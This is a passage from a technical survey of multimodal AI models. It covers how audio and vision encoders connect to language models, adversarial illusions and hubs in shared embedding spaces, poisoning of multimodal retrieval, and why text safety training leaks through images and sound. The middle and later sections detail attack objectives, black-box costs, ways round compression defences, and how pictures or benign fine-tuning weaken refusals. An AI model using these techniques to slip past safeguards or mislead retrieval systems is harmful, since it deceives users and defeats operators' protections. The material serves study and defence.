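The same design works for sound. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that joins Whisper's encoder to Qwen-7B, a language model from Alibaba. A pooling layer reduces Whisper's 1,500 vectors for a 30-second recording to 750. Alibaba trained the system first on many audio tasks described in ordinary language, then on instructions, and finally on pairs of good and bad answers.

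Whisper's vectors have 1,280 numbers, while Qwen-7B's have 4,096 (*Qwen-Audio*, 2023). *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023) uses a single matrix, as the first LLaVA did, to convert vectors from 1,280 numbers to 4,096, after compressing the sound to 2.5 vectors per second. At a speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is one vector per word. Qwen2-Audio keeps 25 vectors per second, or ten per word.

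Qwen2-Audio also accepts spoken instructions. For example, a user can play the sound of typing and then ask aloud what it is. The language model must distinguish the spoken request from the sound it should describe, although both arrive as soft tokens.

For video, Flamingo samples one frame per second, encodes each frame separately and adds trained vectors that mark the time. Its resampler then reduces the whole clip to 64 vectors, the same number it produces for one photograph. Qwen3-VL marks time more simply, by placing a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames.

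### Open models from 2025 and 2026

Qwen3-VL still consists of an encoder, a connector and a language model. Its encoder is a further trained version of SigLIP 2, and its two-layer connector merges each square of four patches into one soft token, so a grid of 24 by 24 patches would become 144 soft tokens instead of 576. Alibaba trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then trained all three parts on about 2.1 trillion more.

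Qwen3-VL also adds image information inside the language model, as Flamingo did, but without cross-attention. It takes vectors from three levels of the encoder, converts them with separate connectors, and adds the results to the vectors in the language model's first three layers. This technique, called DeepStack, makes details from earlier encoder layers available without lengthening the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite models use a variant of it.

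Smaller models remain closer to LLaVA. *VisionPangu* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that joins an encoder from another vision-language model to a small language model through a simple connector.

Falcon3-Audio uses a Whisper encoder and pools its output to 25 vectors per second, according to *Competitive Audio-Language Models with Data-Efficient Single-Stage Training on Public Data* (2025). Alibaba instead trained a new encoder for Qwen3-Omni on 20 million hours of audio. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), 90% of this training was speech recognition and only 10% was broader audio understanding.

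### Three assumptions behind the design

The first assumption is that the encoder kept whatever the user will ask about. CLIP's encoder may have discarded details that captions leave out, and when the encoder is frozen, as in LLaVA, later training can't recover them. In Flamingo, replacing DeepMind's encoder with CLIP's lowered the overall score by 5.8 points. Training the encoder with the other parts, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL, makes this assumption less risky because errors in the answers can then change what the encoder keeps.

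The design also assumes that the connector preserves this information in a form the language model can use. BLIP-2's Q-Former selects its 32 vectors without access to the user's question, so it can't keep more detail about a small sign in the background when the question is about that sign. LLaVA keeps one vector per patch, but its language model may still be unable to use all the information in those vectors. When Lee and colleagues trained their connector further on 1,000 examples of matching points between pictures, accuracy on a separate test of this skill rose from 26% to 56%. The encoder and the language model had not changed, so the encoder's output must already have contained useful information that the original connector didn't make available. Later studies measured such losses directly.

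Finally, the design assumes that the language model treats soft tokens as it treats words. Lee and colleagues found an exception when they trained the connector only on single pictures and then gave GLM-5.2 several at once. The model gave no usable answer to 44.5% of the questions, compared with 1.7% for the same questions without pictures.

Soft tokens can also change how a language model behaves. Lee and colleagues first trained their connectors on examples with answers but no written reasoning. When they attached one to a small frozen language model and switched on its reasoning mode, the model wrote out its reasoning for only 19% of the MMMU-Pro questions. The model's parameters had not changed, so the soft tokens were acting like an instruction to skip the reasoning. Further training of the connector restored the written reasoning. If soft tokens can suppress reasoning, they may also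 weaken other behaviour that a model learned from text, such as refusing harmful requests.

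## Many modalities in one space, and inputs perturbed to match a chosen meaning (2023)

CLIP's shared space holds only images and text. Adding sound the same way would take a huge number of captioned recordings, and each further modality would need examples matched with every other modality, so six modalities would require data for 15 pairs. In 2023, researchers at Meta built a usable space for six modalities with data for only five of those pairs. The same year, another group showed that slightly altering a photograph or recording could give it almost any meaning in such a space.

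### Images as the common partner

In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) embedded images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings in one space. They matched each of the other five modalities only with images, because images occur alongside almost everything else. Videos have soundtracks, depth cameras photograph the scene they measure, and someone wearing a camera can also wear a motion sensor.

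*ImageBind* started with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, froze both of its encoders, and trained a new encoder for each of the other four modalities with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. For sound, the matched pairs are two-second clips and frames from the same videos, so the audio encoder is trained without captions. *Wav2CLIP* (2021) had already trained an audio encoder on videos this way, with CLIP frozen, and *ImageBind* extended the approach to several modalities.

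### Emergent cross-modal alignment

After this training, ImageBind can pick the right label for a recording of a barking dog, although no training example paired a sound with text. *Emergent cross-modal alignment* means that matching inputs from two modalities get similar embeddings even though training never paired those modalities. Girdhar and colleagues call classification that relies on this alignment "emergent zero-shot".

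Two vectors matched to the same image are not necessarily close to each other, because neither has to be very close to the image. A cosine similarity of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so a recording and a caption that each have that similarity to a photograph of a dog could be about 145 degrees apart.

The contrast with other images explains this better. Training makes the barking more similar to pictures of dogs than to other pictures, and CLIP-style training had already done the same for the word "dog". Both vectors therefore have a component in the direction that separates pictures of dogs from the rest. If that component is 0.3 in each vector and the remaining parts are unrelated, the similarity between the recording and the word is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, measured an average similarity of 0.11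 between recordings and their correct labels in ImageBind, and 0.01 between recordings and random labels. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so it can be right even when all the scores are low.

The table shows ImageBind's accuracy on each modality without any text training for that modality. It also shows the best result from systems trained for the task, where Girdhar and colleagues report one.

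| Input | Classes | ImageBind | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 50 | 66.9% | 97.0% |
| Depth maps of indoor scenes | 10 | 54.0% | 76.7% |
| Motion readings from a camera wearer | 108 | 25.0% | not given |
| Thermal images, person or no person | 2 | 63.4% | not given |

The thermal result is weak, since guessing would be right half the time. The motion result is more impressive than it looks, because guessing among 108 activities would be right about 1% of the time. Whole captions are harder to match than labels. Given the caption of one of 1,045 recordings, ImageBind ranked that recording first only 6.0% of the time and in the top ten 28.4% of the time.

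Everything in this space depends on the images. When Girdhar and colleagues kept the audio encoder the same size and used a larger image encoder, accuracy on one part of ESC-50 rose from 56.7% to 60.3%. When they heavily distorted the video frames during training, accuracy fell to 22.6%.

### AudioCLIP's direct route

In *AudioCLIP*, Guzhov, Raue and colleagues (2021) had trained a model on all three pairings of sound, images and text. They used AudioSet, about 1.8 million YouTube clips labelled with the sounds in them. Each training example had a clip's soundtrack, a frame from its video and the names of its sound classes, so the model learned to match sound with text directly rather than as an emergent effect.

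AudioCLIP classified 68.6% of ESC-50's sounds correctly, slightly more than ImageBind's 66.9%, while people get 81.3%. On AudioSet, AudioCLIP's average precision was 28.4%, well above ImageBind's 17.6%, but AudioCLIP had been trained on AudioSet's class names.

AudioCLIP also shows why Meta froze the image and text encoders. Guzhov and colleagues first trained only the audio encoder, and the model scored 40.5% on ImageNet. They then trained all three encoders together on AudioSet, which barely changed accuracy on ESC-50 but lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 21.8%. ImageBind kept OpenCLIP's 77.7%, though its image encoder was also much stronger to begin with.

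### A perturbation that works on every task

A component that accepts embeddings from a shared space can use them whichever modality they came from. Girdhar and colleagues took an object detector that normally receives a text embedding of the thing to look for, and instead gave it ImageBind's embedding of a bark. The detector found the dog without retraining. They also gave sound embeddings to an image generator, which produced pictures from them. By adding the embedding of a picture of fruit to that of birdsong, they retrieved photographs of birds among fruit.

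This convenience also helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues use the term *adversarial illusion* for an image or sound that seems unchanged to a person but whose embedding lies close to an unrelated target in another modality. The attacker's objective fits on one line:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original image or sound, δ is the perturbation, ε is the most that any single value may move, and *y* is the target, such as a sentence. The functions *f* and *g* are the encoders for the two modalities. The formula has no term for a classifier, a search engine or an image generator. Each of those receives only the vector, so an attacker who controls the vector can mislead them all without knowing which one a product uses.

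The target can belong to a modality that the product doesn't accept. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an app that takes photographs as input and produces spoken descriptions of them. An attacker could choose any sentence as the target and submit a photograph altered to match it, even though the app doesn't accept text.

They tested several such components on ImageBind with full access to the encoders. At a bound of 16/255, a classifier gave all of the perturbed photographs the attacker's label. An image generator working from the perturbed photographs' embeddings drew pictures that a separate classifier recognised as the target 64% of the time, which is high given that only 42% of its pictures from unaltered photographs were recognisable as the right object. In another test, the target was "A criminal with a gun" and the inputs were harmless thermal pictures of streets and pedestrians.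 A language model that receives ImageBind's embeddings described something unsafe in about two thirds of the perturbed pictures and in none of the originals. Once the perturbation was large enough, perturbed recordings of ordinary sounds got the attacker's label, or came first in a search for the attacker's caption, at least 99% of the time.

### Why true matches offer little protection

In a search for "beagle", the perturbed picture can rank above real photographs of beagles, because true matches across modalities are only loosely similar. In ImageBind, a photograph and its correct label had an average similarity of 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while a photograph and a random label averaged 0.09. Perturbing the photograph raised this second average to 0.57 when each colour value could change by at most 1/255, and to 0.96 at 16/255. In AudioCLIP, true matches averaged 0.14 and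 photographs perturbed at 16/255 averaged 0.78.

The next table applies ImageBind's figures to an invented photo library. One beagle photo has the average similarity for a true match, and the other two are one standard deviation above and below it. The van photo starts at the average for an unrelated photo.

| Photograph | No attack | Van perturbed, 1/255 | Van perturbed, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
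| Beagle on a lawn | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Beagle asleep | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Beagle in the snow | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Delivery van | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

At the smaller bound, the van moves from last place to first, and it would stay first even if the library held more beagles. At the larger bound, its score is 13 standard deviations above the average for a true match.

True matches score low because of the modality gap. The attacker can overcome that gap for a single image by adjusting any of its pixels to move its vector towards a chosen point.

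A search engine could treat a similarity of 0.96 between a photograph and a phrase as suspicious, since real pairs never come near it, but an attacker can stop perturbing the photograph at a lower similarity. In one of the experiments where the attacker had less access, perturbed photographs had an average similarity of only 0.26 with their targets, slightly below the average for true matches, and ImageBind's classifier still assigned the attacker's label to 98% of them. The image generator required a higher similarity, drawing the target in none of the tests at 0.26 and in 38% of them at 0.37.

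### Attacks with less access

Zhang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks. Some were developed on OpenCLIP models and transferred to the target, while others queried the target for the embeddings of altered pictures. Titan is a commercial embedding model from Amazon whose design is not public.

| Encoder | What the attacker could use | Attacker's label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Full access | 100% |
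| AudioCLIP | Full access | 100% |
| ImageBind | Two OpenCLIP models | 100% |
| AudioCLIP, partly trained | Two OpenCLIP models | 90% |
| ImageBind | Queries only | 98% |
| AudioCLIP | Queries only | 100% |
| Titan | Queries only | 30% |
| Titan | OpenCLIP models, then queries | 42% |

The two transfer results are less general than they appear. ImageBind's image encoder is a frozen OpenCLIP vision transformer, so a perturbation computed on an OpenCLIP vision transformer was likely to work on it. The 90% applies to a version of AudioCLIP from partway through training, which was still close to CLIP. Perturbations didn't transfer to the finished AudioCLIP. They also had success rates of only 0% or 1% when transferred from a vision transformer to a convolutional network or the reverse. Using one model of each kind together overcame this, but the targets were still closely related to the models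 the attacker used.

Titan is the better test of a real product, though the test used only 50 photographs. The attack worked on 21 of them (42%). It took about 18,000 queries per photograph on average, which cost a little over a dollar at Amazon's prices. Only 3% of the perturbations worked before any queries. Even when it succeeded, the attack was weaker than the one on ImageBind. Perturbed photographs had an average similarity of 0.42 with their targets, compared with 0.47 for true matches. That is enough for the target label to win in classification, but in a search many of these photographs would rank below the genuine results.

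### Countermeasures

The simplest defence Zhang and colleagues tested was to compress every picture before encoding it, which removes much of the fine detail that makes up a perturbation. Compression reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When the attacker accounted for compression, the rates rose back to 88% and 94%, respectively.

Another defence compares a picture's embedding with those of slightly altered copies, such as blurred or flipped ones. In ImageBind, ordinary photographs had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies, while perturbed ones averaged 0.37. The comparison would therefore work well against attackers who don't account for it. But images perturbed to survive compression averaged 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary photographs.

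Guaranteeing that an encoder resists perturbed inputs would be better than detecting them, but it is hard to say what to guarantee. One option is that no change below a certain size will move the embedding far. Zhang and colleagues constructed two changes of equal size to a picture, one that left it looking the same and one that made it visibly different. The embedding should stay nearly the same after the first change and move after the second, so no single limit on size is right. The researchers also expected that training on perturbed examples would greatly reduce accuracy, which later work on robust encoders tested.

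### CrossFire

Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, changed the target instead of the perturbation. Their attack, CrossFire, first converts the attacker's phrase into the same modality as the input, for example by using an image generator to turn "A huge tiger" into a picture, and then perturbs a photograph to match that picture. This turns a cross-modal attack into one within a single modality, as when Salman and colleagues matched pictures to unrelated pictures.

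When ImageNet photographs were perturbed within a bound of 16/255, a generator given their embeddings produced an image of a tiger 98% of the time. The figure was 51% when Dou and colleagues reran Zhang and colleagues' method. Both methods brought the photographs very close to their own targets, with similarities of 0.97 and 0.93, so the choice of target seems to account for most of the difference. When Dou and colleagues compared a real photograph of a tiger with both targets, its similarity was 0.67 with the drawing and 0.29 with the phrase. A photograph that closely matches the phrase ends up among the text embeddings, far from the embeddings of real tiger pictures.

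The evidence behind the 98% success rate is narrow. Most tests used a single phrase and 100 files from each dataset, and the classifier that judged the generated pictures chose from only ten animals. For "A dog is playing ball", where the picture had to show both the dog and the ball, success fell to 56%. Dou and colleagues also report 92% in a test where the attacker didn't know the target's encoder. But the target used OpenCLIP, and the attacker used ImageBind, which took its image encoder from OpenCLIP, so the result may be weak evidence about unrelated encoders.

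They tried six defences, including resizing, rotation, compression and noise removal. None reduced the share of tiger pictures below 87%. Compression left it at 91%, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported 5%. The two groups used different targets and measured different outcomes, so it isn't clear that CrossFire itself is harder to remove.

### One picture for thousands of searches

The attacks described so far each match one input with one target, but a spammer would rather have a picture that appears in everyone's search results. Such items, called *hubs*, occur naturally in high-dimensional spaces and are unusually close to many unrelated queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) created them deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*.

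One experiment used ImageBind to search 5,000 COCO photographs with 25,000 captions. The top natural hub, meaning the unaltered photograph that came first most often, did so for 102 captions. One perturbed photograph came first for 21,136, although the attacker had used only 100 of the captions to make it. The correct photograph came first for 48% of captions before the attack and 11% after. But it usually dropped only one place, so it stayed among the first ten results about as often as before.

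This works because the captions all lie in a narrow cone. Let *m* be the average of *n* caption embeddings $y_i$, each of length 1. The average similarity between a caption and the direction of *m* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i\cdot m}{\|m\|}=\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|}=\|m\|$$

and $\|m\|^2$ is the average similarity between two captions. Zhang and colleagues found that this average was 0.219 in ImageBind, which gives a value of about 0.47 for $\|m\|$. They measured 0.454. A photograph and its own caption averaged only 0.311. So a picture whose embedding pointed in the captions' average direction would be closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photograph is. The perturbed photographs got most of the way there, with an average similarity to the captions of 0.392.

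The same trick was less effective when people searched with a picture instead of a phrase, probably because a true match is harder to beat when there is no modality gap between query and result. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the perturbed one came first in only 5.5% of searches, though it was among the first ten results in 88%. When people searched for sound recordings by caption, a perturbed recording came first 52% of the time.

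A hub can also target one subject. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and made hubs for particular groups. These hubs ranked first for all the captions in their own group and for 8.6% of other captions. When they defined the subject by a single word, the hub ranked first for 29% of the captions containing that word and for almost none of the others.

Search engines can correct for natural hubs by lowering the score of any item that comes up too often across a large sample of typical queries. This correction cut the general hub's share of first places from 85% to 0%, but it did almost nothing against the hubs for groups, which still came first 95% of the time. Most queries in a typical sample concern other subjects, so a hub for one subject doesn't stand out. The correction also takes a lot of computation, because the engine must redo part of the calculation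 whenever someone adds a picture.

Attackers without full access had mixed results. Hubs computed on other models ranked first for 77% of captions in ImageBind but only 0.2% in AudioCLIP. Hubs computed with queries alone ranked first for 0.7% of captions in ImageBind and 4.6% in AudioCLIP. An attack on one label needs far less precision than an attack on thousands of captions at once, which may be why queries were enough for the earlier illusions.

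### Search results that feed a language model

Many systems now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a language model answers the user's question using search results. An attacker who plants an item in the searched data succeeds only if the search returns it and it changes the answer.

Planted text is often enough to mislead a system that searches only text. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) reports that it isn't enough for systems that retrieve pictures, because it has too little effect on the comparison between a written query and an image. The paper therefore studies attacks on that comparison. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) instead plants pictures together with matching text, and compares this with several alternatives, including a picture perturbed to resemble the user's own picture in CLIP's space.

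*Vis-Poison* (2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can publish one altered picture per question, controls no text, and has no access to the search engine, the language model or their instructions. The picture is relevant to the question, so the search is likely to return it, but one detail in it is false. For example, it could be a photograph of a statue with an altered date on its plaque. In one of the two designs studied, the system finds pictures by searching model-written captions. These describe the main subject and tend to leave out small details, so the alteration doesn't show at that stage. When the user asks about that detail, the language model examines it and repeats the false answer. Checking for suspicious embeddings would probably not catch the altered photograph, because it does show the statue.

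## Why safety training in text does not fully cover images and sound (from 2023)

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, mostly with examples in text. In 2023 researchers found that vision-language models could answer requests they refused in text when part of the input was an image. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* that even a blank image could be enough. They compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on seven sets of harmful requests. On average, Vicuna answered unsafely 12.4% of the time when given only text, and LLaVA-1.5 did so 50.4% of the time when given images too. The difference was largest on FigStep, a test that puts the request in the image as writing, where the rates were 0.5% for Vicuna and 59.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

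Newer models do better when the harmful request is in text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten open models from 2025 and 2026 the same harmful requests with no picture, a blank one, a harmless photograph or a harmful image. Five of the models refused more than 90% of the requests whatever the picture was. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 90.7% without a picture to 76.9% with a harmful one, while the small Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any picture than with none. Models usually refuse these requests in text, so borderline requests might give a different result. The larger weakness now appears when the text is harmless and the harm is in the picture.

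There are four main explanations for these failures, and all of them can be true at once.

### Inputs unlike those in the safety training

In text-based safety training, a language model learns to refuse harmful requests that reach it as word embeddings. An image's soft tokens can move the model's internal values, or *activations*, into a range that this training did not cover.

To study this, researchers compute a *refusal direction*. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took the average activations for harmful texts that a model refused and subtracted the average for harmless texts that it answered:

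$$d=\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{answered}}$$

Once *d* is scaled to length 1, its dot product with the activations for a new input measures how far the input lies towards refusal. Suppose harmful texts score 5, harmless texts score 1, and the model refuses anything above 3. If the mere presence of a picture lowers the score by 3, a harmful picture scores 2 and the model answers it. If it raises the score by 3, a harmless picture scores 4 and the model refuses it.

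Studies have found that pictures can shift a model's activations either towards those of harmless requests or towards refusal. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeSteer* that, in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, requests with the harmful content in a picture lay closer to harmless requests than requests with the harmful content in text did. They based this on a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which can distort distances. In Gemma 3, by contrast, D'Incà and colleagues found that both safe and unsafe pictures lay far towards refusal. When they amplified the refusal direction at one layer, the model rejected 96.4% of the safe pictures.

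D'Incà and colleagues then estimated the shift by averaging the activations for plain, randomly coloured images, and subtracted it. After that, unsafe pictures were closer to the texts the model refused, and safe pictures were closer to the texts it answered. The model had therefore already represented the difference between safe and unsafe pictures, but a component common to all pictures had hidden it.

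### The gap left by pretraining

The modality gap inside a vision-language model is between soft tokens and word embeddings, not between CLIP's image and text embeddings. In one version of LLaVA-1.5, Yang and colleagues found that image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another.

Across about five models, the size of the gap had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers, or 0.78 when the gap was measured straight after the first training stage. With so few models, correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

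Their experiment with a smaller gap is better evidence. Their method, REGAP, adds a term to the loss in the first training stage:

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a-t_b\|^2$$

Here $v_a$ is one of the image's *m* soft tokens and $t_b$ is the embedding of one of the *n* text tokens paired with the image. The word embeddings are frozen, so the term is smallest when every soft token equals the average of the text embeddings. Used alone, it would make all of an image's soft tokens identical. The ordinary captioning loss counteracts this, and Yang and colleagues scaled the new term so that neither loss dominated. REGAP needs no examples of harmful requests.

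The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Test | Vicuna, text only | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 with REGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with related photographs | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| The same requests with adversarially perturbed images | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
| Pictures combining an image and writing | 2.6 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| FigStep | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of all seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

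The paper's reported improvement of "up to 16.3%" is the 16.3-point drop in the first row. The average drop was 5.6 points, about a seventh of the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna. The result on FigStep hardly changed. REGAP also lowered the average score on ten tests of general ability from 49.6 to 48.5. Accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 58.2% to 55.6%, perhaps because pulling all soft tokens towards one point blurs fine detail.

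The average rate of unsafe answers fell more in two other models, from 39.5% to 30.6% in ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% in MiniGPT-4. But Yang and colleagues had trained both on reduced datasets, and MiniGPT-4 was too weak to follow the instructions in four of the seven tests. The gap seems to weaken refusals, but closing it undid only a small part of the damage in LLaVA-1.5.

### Harmless training that erodes refusals

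LLaVA-1.5 also differs from Vicuna because its second training stage changed the language model by training it on examples of helpful answers about pictures. Earlier work on text had shown that further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tested this with sound. They took three models that accept speech and trained them further on ordinary spoken questions and answers, leaving the audio encoders frozen. They picked the recordings at random in some runs, and in others picked harmless recordings whose embeddings were closest to those of harmful requests, because training a model to respond helpfully to these recordings might also make it respond helpfully to the harmful requests.

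The table gives the percentage of spoken harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark that received a harmful answer. Each training run used a quarter of the recordings. The last column shows the most damaging way of measuring closeness for each model.

| Model | Before training | Random quarter | Closest quarter | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 87.12 | Meaning of the transcript |
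| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 21.35 | Whisper's embedding |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 30.09 | The model's own encoder |

The 87% is an extreme case. On a second benchmark, the same version of Kimi-Audio went from 14.16% to only 26.30%, and training on the closest half of the recordings instead of the closest quarter produced 27.50% on AdvBench. Training on a random half made Kimi-Audio slightly safer. But most of the random selections made models somewhat less safe, so a developer with no bad intentions could weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

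Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but stop refusing them. In the late layers of two models, activations moved away from the refusal direction after the training. This is weak evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the original model had answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, so one side of the comparison used to define the direction was a single example. Stronger evidence comes from adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, which reduced harmful answers on AdvBench to nearly zero in a badly affected version of each model. The instruction would be unlikely to work this well if the models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

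Training on sound can be safer than training on text. Roh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.42% of requests after training on the recordings and 16.35% after training on transcripts of them. Audio Flamingo 3, however, became safer than before when trained on the transcripts, giving harmful answers to 2.12% of requests. The researchers attribute the difference between the models to their connectors, since Audio Flamingo 3 compresses its encoder's output more than Qwen2.5-Omni does.

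Choosing the recordings farthest from harmful requests kept Audio Flamingo 3 below its original rate in every test, but Qwen2.5-Omni's rate still rose to as much as 10.77% on AdvBench. All three models have encoders from the Whisper family, and one speech synthesiser produced all the harmful requests, so other encoders and real voices could give different results.

### Harm that appears only in combination

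Someone who is very cold asks for the warmest place to put their hands and attaches a photograph of a fire. The question and the photograph are each harmless, but a model that recommends the fire could get the person hurt. A filter that checks the text and the image separately would not catch this.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *cross-modal safety drift* for cases in which a picture makes a harmless text unsafe. The picture may be harmful by itself or only in combination with the text. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harm was explicit in the text and 53.3% of the time when it depended on the picture.

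They read 200 of the model's unsafe answers and sorted them into two patterns. In 37%, the model overlooked the visual risk. For example, a user asked how to get a message across in a high-pressure situation, and the picture showed a woman holding a gun. The model gave general tips on clear communication. In the other 63%, the model described or responded to the risky object but raised no concern. When a user asked about swapping parts of "this mechanical item", the model identified a firearm and then gave advice.

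The second pattern can't come from an encoder that discarded the information about the danger, because the danger appears in the model's output. Some cases of the first pattern may also belong to the second, since a model can represent something that doesn't appear in its output.

Xiao and colleagues also examined attention in the layers that most affect refusal. When a request contained explicitly harmful words, those words received 16.23% of the attention directed at text. In failed cases with a harmful picture, the soft tokens for the harmful content received 2.98% of the attention directed at the image. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because an image has many more tokens than a short question. But when the researchers changed the model's activations to make it more cautious, attention to those soft tokens rose, which suggests that caution and attention to harmful content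 are linked.

Li and colleagues also found that refusals depended on words. They paired harmful pictures with a neutral question that asked for the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models, and from 62% to 100% when the picture contained the harmful request as writing. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the harmful pictures and 89.2% of the written requests. Harmful requests written in pictures had easily got past LLaVA-1.5, but these newer models seem to recognise the words, which a photograph of the same activity lacks, and treat them much like typed ones.

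### Whether text and images share refusal features

If a model had one set of internal features for refusing harmful text and another for refusing harmful images, training the text features would do little to make it refuse harmful images. Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause refusals. They replaced each candidate neuron's value with its average for harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "I cannot". Because other neurons can take over when one is switched off, they switched off the neurons they had found and searched again.

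Each model had between 48 and 130 such neurons for harmful text, less than 0.01% of its total on average, and between 0 and 9 for harmful images paired with a neutral question. Switching off the image neurons reduced refusals for similar pictures but had no consistent effect on pictures from other sources. Switching off the text neurons reduced refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral question by 20 percentage points on average, whereas switching off the image neurons raised them by an average of 5 points.

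Li and colleagues also argue that text safety lies in about 5 directions and visual safety in at least 50. The evidence for the first number is thin. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing 5 directions computed from text lowered refusals by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. The extra directions added little, but this doesn't show that the first five contain most of what makes the model refuse. For images, the effect grew from 33 points with 5 directions to 53 with 50, which suggests that the visual signal is more spread out. The contrast between text and image neurons also held in the four models that their makers describe as multimodal from the start.

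D'Incà and colleagues seem at first to contradict this, because they found that refusal directions computed from text also work on images and video. At most layers, strengthening the text direction raised refusals of unsafe pictures more than of safe ones. Their full method, which subtracts the visual shift, raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmful requests in a video test by 59.4 percentage points.

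The two findings are consistent if text and images share the features that produce a refusal but images activate them less reliably. On this account, harmful text activates a small, well-trained set of neurons, while harmful images produce a weaker, more scattered signal. Amplifying the shared features would then make refusal more likely for both.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit by Lee, Shu and Xiong, separates recognising harm from refusing it. They studied models trained to refuse combinations such as the cold hands and the fire. Using nine standard methods, they found directions in the activations that distinguished harmful combinations from harmless ones, in some cases almost perfectly. If those directions caused the refusals, removing them should have made the models comply, but removing any one of five of them from Qwen2.5-VL reduced safe answers less than removing random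 directions did. Removing some of the others reduced safe answers further, but only by making much of the output incoherent.

With full access to the models, Lee and colleagues could also alter the features that did control refusal. This cut safe answers by up to 65 percentage points and also weakened refusals of explicitly harmful text, while almost all the output remained coherent. Refusals of harmful text and of harmful combinations therefore seem to depend on shared features, although the models recognise the two kinds of harm differently. Training Qwen2.5-VL to withstand changes to its activations reduced the drop in safe answers from about 65 points to 22.

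### Repairs compared

A repair has to be judged on unsafe answers, needless refusals and general usefulness together, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The table shows these measures before and after each of several repairs. A dash means the main results do not include that measure.

| Repair | Model | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
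| Safety data, 1,400 examples | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.7% → 30.5% | 0.2% → 7.0% | – |
| Safety data and reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.7% → 38.9% | 0.2% → 42.3% | – |
| REGAP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.4% → 44.8% | – | 49.6 → 48.5 |
| SafeSteer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8% → 23.4% | 15.8% → 14.0% | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% → 1.8% | 21.3% → 15.4% | 57.5 → 52.2 |
| SafeSteer | Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.6% → 0.6% | 22.2% → 11.3% | 46.6 → 56.0 |
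| SRT | Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | – | 95.1 → 94.0 |

The rows use different tests and judges, so only the change within a row is informative. For example, on MM-SafetyBench, a common set of harmful requests with pictures, Zeng and colleagues reported that 2.7% of the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were unsafe, while Xiao and colleagues reported 43.1%.

**Multimodal safety data.** The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues, who measured safety on harmful combinations. They wrote two questions for each of 700 photographs, one harmless and one that became harmful when paired with the photograph, and trained the model to answer the first and refuse the second. This worked better than Pragma-VL, a much more resource-intensive method that uses reinforcement learning and about 123,000 annotated items, and it caused far fewer needless refusals. The harmless questions probably helped by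 teaching the model that the same photograph does not always call for a refusal. However, Qwen3-VL-32B both generated the training examples and judged the answers, which may have favoured Lee and colleagues' method. The audit also shows that good scores like these don't guarantee refusals that survive tampering.

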